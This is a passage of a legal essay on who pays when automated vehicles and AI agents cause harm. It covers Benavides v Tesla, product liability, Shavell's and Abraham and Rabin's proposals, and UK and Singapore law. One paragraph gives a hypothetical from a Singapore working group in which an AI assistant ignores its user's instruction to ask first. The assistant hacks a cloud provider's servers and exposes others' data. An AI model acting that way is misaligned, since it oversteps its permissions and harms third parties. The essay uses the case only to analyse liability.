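If the claimants prove that Tesla tested Autopilot too little, they must also prove that this caused the crash. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened even if the defendant had taken proper care, which may be hard to determine when the software is opaque. Soh points out that courts have relaxed this test before, when the scientific evidence was inconclusive, by asking whether the defendant made a "material contribution" to the harm or to the risk of it.

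The leading cases are about industrial disease. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker breathed in silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The employer was liable because dust from that source had contributed materially to his illness. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973), the employer had provided no showers, and nobody could say whether washing would have prevented the worker's dermatitis. The employer was still liable because the lack of showers had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The House of Lords made each employer pay according to its share of the risk. Parliament soon reversed that result, but only for mesothelioma.

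*Barker* is close to what Soh wants for automated vehicles, where several careless controllers might each pay for the risk they added. But English courts have kept this exception narrow, and a crash is unlike a disease that develops over years of exposure. A claim over a crash may not need the exception, because engineers can often feed the recorded sensor data into a corrected version of the software and see whether it makes the same mistake. If the claimant can get the data and the software, this test could answer the ordinary causation question fairly well.

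A defendant whose carelessness was a factual cause of the harm may still escape liability if the court regards someone else as responsible in law. Soh illustrates this with *Wright v Lodge* (1993). Shepherd had negligently left a broken-down car on the road, and Lodge, driving a lorry recklessly, ran into it. The lorry spun into oncoming traffic, injuring one person and killing another. The court attributed the injury and the death entirely to Lodge, because his speed and recklessness were the main reason the lorry ended up on the other side of the road.

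Soh compares Tesla's software to Lodge and says a court would have to decide who had the most control over the risks that materialised. The comparison suits *Hudson* and *Muwafi*, since one involved a stalled vehicle and the other a second collision. But *Wright* doesn't support him as well as he suggests. He expects courts mostly to divide liability among the controllers, but in *Wright* the court held only Lodge liable, although Shepherd had also been careless. It did so because Lodge had driven so badly, which is a judgment about fault rather than control, since Shepherd had as much control over where she left her car as Lodge had over his speed.

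### Dividing the damages

Jurors in Florida had to divide responsibility between a driver and a developer in *Benavides v Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour and overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it didn't brake or sound an alert.

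The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It put the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), and Angulo's at $70 million, which Tesla (2025) called excessive in its motion for a new trial. Tesla's 33% share of the combined $129 million was $42.57 million, with $19.47 million for the parents and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total to about $243 million.

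McGee's share of the losses was $86.43 million, but he was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Tesla did not have to cover his share. When two wrongdoers cause the same loss, each is normally liable to the victim for all of it in England, and in Australia for personal injury. Under those rules, the victims could have claimed up to $129 million from Tesla on the same jury findings, less what McGee had paid, and Tesla would have had to recover a contribution from him. So even if courts adopt Soh's idea of apportionment, they must still decide whether the victim or the other defendants bear the loss when one controller can't pay.

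The split would matter even more to a driver who sued. Marquette Law School notes that a driver who was 67% responsible would recover nothing in most American states. California is an exception, so if a jury had split fault the same way between Huang and Tesla, his family would have recovered a third of their losses. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found for Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

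*Benavides* supports Soh's view that a company can be responsible for risks it determined long before a crash. It was undisputed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the collision in the last five seconds. But Tesla had already made decisions about risk that nobody in the car could have made. It let drivers use Autopilot on that kind of road, although its own manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. It also let McGee restore Autopilot after a "strikeout" for inattentive driving by putting the car in park and then back into drive, and the system recorded 23 strikeouts against him in the three months he owned the car.

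The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), but Tesla appealed, so the verdict may not last. Tesla argues that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, and that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending that summer.

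### Claims for a defective product

The victims in *Benavides* won under product liability, not negligence. Judge Bloom had dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, as Stempel (2025) reported, and the jury decided their claims of defective design and failure to warn. Product liability makes a maker or supplier pay for harm caused by a defective product. In its strict form, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

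*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, so that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The victims said the car should have had software that blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that few cars had these features in 2019 and that braking for obstacles outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

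This is very close to an argument about what a careful company would have done, which is why Casey considers the word "strict" misleading for design defects. Still, product liability would have made the case somewhat easier for Huang's family. According to Legal Reader, they alleged both that Tesla had marketed Autopilot negligently and that Autopilot was defective because it couldn't detect certain stationary objects. To prove the defect, they could have focused on what the car couldn't do, without finding out who at Tesla had decided what.

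Control matters little in traditional product liability, because the manufacturer is liable for the state of the product at the time of sale. But a company can now change how a car drives years after the sale by updating its software. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, addresses this by treating a manufacturer as in control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. The manufacturer can therefore be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. This concept of control is close to Soh's idea of legal control, although in the directive it mainly determines how long the manufacturer's responsibility lasts.

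The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, that it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that the defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered. Where the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely, and a similar rule applies to causation. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In a case like Huang's, the family could argue that steering into a median was an obvious malfunction, without having to show that Tesla had exclusive control. His inattention could reduce their damages but not what Tesla owed the driver of the second car, because under the directive a third party's contribution does not lower the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

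The directive generally does not apply to a company that only operates a fleet or to an owner who picks an aggressive setting, so victims would still have to sue them under national law.

Britain has left the EU, so the directive does not bind it. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is unclear how far that covers software. The Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of the Act in 2025. Currently, a manufacturer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. If an update made a car swerve into a median three years after the sale, the manufacturer could rely on that defence, and the victim might have to sue in negligence instead.

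## Strict liability and pay-first schemes, in theory and in UK and Singapore law

Suppose a developer tests its driving software thoroughly and a fleet operator looks after its cars, but one of the cars still hits a cyclist because of low sun and fresh road markings, a combination no careful engineer would have thought to test. On Soh's account, both companies had legal control because they were in a position to determine the risk. But neither was careless, so the cyclist's negligence claim fails and the cyclist bears the loss despite having the least control.

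Members of Singapore's legal community discussed a similar problem between March and May 2026, when a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), asked them who should answer for harm involving AI agents. Soh joined this working group, but IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) doesn't attribute views to individuals. Employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part, and such companies might have to pay more under stricter rules.

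Most of the group thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. But they expected claimants to have serious trouble in practice, because an agent may run on one company's model, use another company's tools and follow a user's instructions. Some members said courts had handled difficult evidence before, but others thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to find out what went wrong in a system that had learned from data.

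To see how a negligence claim might go, the group imagined a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has told it to ask her before doing anything sensitive. Her details are in an online document, but the cloud service hosting it is down for maintenance. Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so the agent hacks into the cloud provider's servers, disrupting the service and exposing other people's data to identity thieves.

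The group listed what each party controlled and asked what it could reasonably have done. For example, the developer could have trained the model to follow instructions, and the company selling the assistant could have tested whether it took illegal actions. Some members suggested that greater control could support a duty of care. But the group accepted that the hack might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care.

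Automated vehicles raise a simpler version of this problem. Anyone can foresee that a car might injure someone, so the difficulty in the cyclist's case is mainly that nobody was careless. Alice's case also raises the question of whether the losses are too remote, because it is harder to foresee that an assistant that books classes will break into a server.

The group considered strict liability. Victims could claim against any of several defined companies, which would then divide the cost, partly according to how much control each had. Alternatively, the law could name one company to pay first and let it recover from the others. Some members worried that companies would face open-ended liability, and that those that invested in testing would be treated the same as those that didn't.

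The second worry seems overstated, because a company that tests well should have fewer accidents to pay for. The objection that liability would be open-ended is stronger for general-purpose agents, which can cause many kinds of loss, than for cars. Members who favoured strict liability also argued that a company that released a system it knew to be unpredictable shouldn't escape responsibility by pointing to its precautions.

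### Making the manufacturer or the owner pay

In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), the American tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose compensating victims without asking who was at fault. Under their "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", the manufacturer of a highly automated vehicle would pay for bodily injuries arising out of the vehicle's operation, and victims would give up the right to sue in tort. Workers' compensation applies a similar test to employers, who pay for injuries arising out of the job. Abraham and Rabin would start the scheme once highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles.

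They argue that when people stop driving, manufacturers will be best placed to reduce accidents. They also expect product liability to work poorly, since judges and juries would have to decide whether complex software was defectively designed. Their scheme avoids that question because the cyclist would only need to connect the injury to the operation of the car.

This follows control fairly closely, because the manufacturer determines many of the risks. But it makes a single controller pay even for risks that others determined. Read literally, "arising out of" would cover a crash that happened because a fleet operator neglected the brakes. The manufacturer might respond by building cars that won't run without maintenance, which would be a good result, but until then it would still be paying for the operator's carelessness.

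Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thinks that strict manufacturer liability has serious deficiencies too. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), he proposes strict liability in which the damages go to the state, so that each side of a collision faces its full cost.

A collision between two cars shows why it matters where the money goes. Suppose owner A loses $6,000 and owner B loses $4,000, so the crash costs $10,000 in total. For simplicity, ignore insurance and assume that the owners pay.

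| Rule | Cost to owner A | Cost to owner B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody is liable | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Each owner compensates the other | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Each owner pays the state for the other's loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If the owners compensate each other, A pays $4,000 and gets $6,000 for A's own loss, so A bears only B's loss. Suppose A could have prevented the crash by spending $7,000 on a safer car. That would have been worthwhile because it would have avoided $10,000 of harm. But A would save only $6,000 if nobody were liable and $4,000 if the owners compensated each other, so A wouldn't spend the money. If A had to bear the $6,000 loss and also pay the state $4,000, the safer car would be worth buying.

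In principle a negligence rule could also encourage A to buy the safer car, but the court would have to know what that car cost and how many accidents it prevented. Courts also rarely ask whether a journey was worth making, whereas an owner who faces the full cost of accidents has a reason to make fewer.

The disadvantage is that the payments don't compensate anyone. The owners together bear $20,000 for $10,000 of harm, and the state keeps the difference. Victims would need their own insurance, which is a considerable problem for a pedestrian who has none.

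Shavell's rule also does not assign liability according to control. An owner chooses which car to buy and how often to use it, but the developer determines most of how it drives. Making owners liable would improve the software only if buyers, or more likely their insurers, could tell which cars were safer, and buyers paid less for the others.

Soh responds that proposals of this kind are policy choices and that distributed control makes them possible. This is a good reply to the claim that manufacturer liability must break with the past. It applies better to Abraham and Rabin's proposal than to Shavell's, which would charge each side of a collision the full cost even if one side had contributed much more to it.

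### Britain's insurer pays first

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, including the person in the driver's seat. A victim must show that the vehicle caused the accident and the injury, but need not show carelessness or a defect. If the vehicle is lawfully uninsured, as those of certain public bodies may be, its owner must pay instead.

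The insurer can then recover from anyone who was liable to the victim. Suppose it pays the cyclist £100,000. If it can prove that the developer carelessly skipped a test that would have prevented the crash, it can recover the £100,000 from the developer. If everyone took care and the car had no defect, the insurer recovers nothing and must cover the cost from premiums.

The Act therefore does not use control to determine who pays first, since the insurer had no control over how the car drove. Control matters again when the insurer seeks reimbursement. The insurer will face the same problems of proof as a victim would, but it has more money and may see enough claims to notice that one developer's cars keep making the same mistake.

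However, the insurer's rights are no better than the victim's. For example, the manufacturer might also have a defence against the insurer if the defect arose after the sale.

Parliament also took some account of what users control. A victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. The insurer owes nothing to a person in charge of the vehicle if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let it drive itself when this wasn't appropriate. A policy can exclude an insured person's own injuries caused by forbidden software changes, or by failing to install an update which that person knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. Other victims can still claim, and the insurer may be able to recover the money from the person who made the change or missed the update.

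The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves this arrangement in place and deals mainly with regulation and criminal responsibility. It creates several roles:

- An authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer or the developer, answers to the regulator for the way the vehicle drives.
- A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't controlling it.
- A licensed operator oversees journeys in vehicles that don't need a user-in-charge.

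The Act defines a user-in-charge partly by physical control, although its phrase "in position to exercise control" resembles Soh's definition. This status generally brings immunity from offences arising from how the vehicle drives itself, rather than liability. The immunity ends if the vehicle signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance and whether the vehicle is roadworthy.

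The self-driving entity's role is closer to legal control, since the entity is responsible for risks it determined before the journey. But the Act doesn't require the entity to pay first after an accident. A victim would still normally claim from the insurer.

Little of this has had practical effect yet. The insurer's duty has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles the government has recognised as able to drive themselves, and it had recognised none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full authorisation system in the second half of 2027.

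Ministers need a statement of safety principles to complete the system, and it must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They were still preparing it in June 2026, and the UK government's summary of responses to a call for evidence set out the next steps. This standard doesn't bind a court deciding a negligence claim, though it would be an obvious starting point for a judge.

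### Singapore's choice of a first payer

Singapore's lawyers have considered the same question since at least 2020. That year the law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law, the legal profession's membership body, compared negligence, product liability and no-fault schemes in its *Report on the Attribution of Civil Liability for Accidents Involving Autonomous Cars*. It made no firm recommendation. (Soh joined the committee's subcommittee on robotics and artificial intelligence in 2024, according to his CV, well after the report appeared.)

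Each option had a serious drawback. Negligence law was familiar and could develop case by case, but victims would struggle to prove who had been careless. Product liability would focus on the car, but courts would still have to decide what makes driving software defective. Singapore also has little product liability law to build on. IMDA noted that the existing rules cover only narrow situations, such as consumer goods that fail safety standards. A no-fault scheme would spare victims from having to prove carelessness or a defect, but somebody would have to fund it, and it could weaken the incentive to prevent accidents.

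The Ministry of Transport returned to the question in a public consultation in May 2026. It focused on Level 4 and 5 vehicles and assumed companies would run them as fleets. According to Rajah & Tann's *MOT Consults on Proposed Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, the ministry proposed to move responsibility from individuals to companies as vehicles became fully driverless, because individuals would have less control over the driving and rely more on the companies.

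That is close to Soh's reasoning, though the resemblance doesn't show that the ministry relied on him. The emphasis also differs, since the ministry described responsibility as passing to companies when people lose physical control, while Soh would say the companies had legal control all along.

The ministry divided responsibility among four actors: the entity in charge of the technology, the fleet operator, the safety operator in the vehicle and the remote operator. During testing, a safety operator could still be guilty of a road traffic offence if they caused an accident by failing to respond properly to a request to take over. This rule has the same weakness as relying on the safety driver in the Uber crash, because the company decides how much warning its employee gets.

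The division between the fleet operator and the entity in charge of the technology is also less clear than it looks. In a June 2026 response to the consultation, the Singapore Academy of Law (2026) reported, without adopting, the views of 16 lawyers at a discussion it had organised. One participant pointed out that a fleet operator chooses its technology and can control maintenance through contracts. The participants also noted that installing a software update may require action by the operator, even though the technology company wrote the update. If a known fault injures someone because an update was late, either company may have determined the risk.

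The ministry offered three insurance models to get victims paid sooner. Option A would keep the present fault-based system but require insurers to pay undisputed claims by a deadline. Under Option B, the automated vehicle's insurer would pay in full if the vehicle caused the accident, then recover from any other party at fault. Under Option C, the insurer would always pay and would have no right to recover.

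Rajah & Tann describe the drawbacks the ministry saw. Under Option A, disputed cases could still take a long time to resolve in court. Under Option B, recovery might be difficult, which could raise premiums. Option C might encourage carelessness and make premiums exorbitant, or even make the vehicles uninsurable.

Option B is similar to the British system, and the injury and insurance lawyers at the Academy's discussion preferred it. They wanted victims to claim against one insured company, and most chose the fleet operator. They argued that a technology supplier might have no presence in Singapore, and that a victim shouldn't have to work out which of several companies was at fault. Some of the data and cybersecurity lawyers disagreed with making the operator pay first by default.

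Making the operator pay first matches control quite well, because the operator selects the cars, runs the service and can bargain with its suppliers. But it would pay first even if the fault lay in software it couldn't inspect. Whether the party with control bore the final cost would then depend on how easily the operator's insurer could recover from the developer. Under Option C, the operator would bear that cost through its premiums and the developer would pay nothing.

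The lawyers rejected a no-fault scheme because they feared fraud, carelessness and unsustainable insurance costs, and said the fault-based system should remain. Yet under their preferred option, a victim would need to prove only that the vehicle caused the injury, which for the victim is effectively strict liability. Fault would matter mainly when the companies divided the cost among themselves, or when the victim had also been careless.

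This also explains why most of the injury lawyers saw no need for another of the ministry's ideas, a presumption that the vehicle was defective. If the insurer must pay anyway, the victim doesn't need to prove a defect. The presumption could still help an insurer seeking reimbursement from a developer that holds all the technical records.

The lawyers also opposed "safe harbours", which would protect companies from civil liability in defined circumstances, because they would weaken victims' position. That objection is strong if the victim has to sue the protected company, but weaker under Option B, because Parliament could apply the safe harbour only to claims between companies. The developer would then avoid a share of the cost despite its control, but the cyclist would still receive compensation.

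A pay-first scheme helps victims only if the first payer has enough money to pay them. The injury lawyers were wary of letting companies insure themselves, since a poorly funded local subsidiary could close and leave victims with nothing. They wanted automated vehicles to be allowed on the road only if a regulated insurer covered them, and said insurers shouldn't be able to refuse a claim because hackers or faulty software caused the accident.

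Level 3 vehicles raise a separate problem because a human must take over on request. The ministry asked who should be liable for an accident that happens after a clear request to intervene but before the human takes control. During that time, the human may be looking up from a book and trying to understand the road, while the company has already decided how early the warning comes. On a control-based view, the company should bear most of the responsibility at first, and the case against the human becomes stronger once they have had a realistic chance to respond. Britain's user-in-charge rule makes a similar distinction for criminal offences.

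The Singapore government has not yet turned these options into law. A bill went before Parliament in September. The Ministry of Transport's *First Reading of Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026) describes it as supporting continued safe deployment. It would let road trials continue until the end of 2028, according to *Autonomous vehicles in Singapore* (2026) by NTUC, the national trade union federation. The bill isn't the planned law on liability. In October, the minister of state for transport, Baey Yam Keng, said the government still aimed to introduce new legislation on automated vehicles in 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Pemerintah sasar perkenal undang-undang kenderaan berautonomi pada 2027* (2026).

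The American company Waymo plans to offer fully driverless rides in Singapore in 2028, so the new law could come before its service starts. For now, the trials operate under the existing fault-based insurance system and have not yet shown how it would treat an injured person. The Land Transport Authority's first safety report listed seven incidents, none of which caused injury or death, according to CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA’s first report* (2026).
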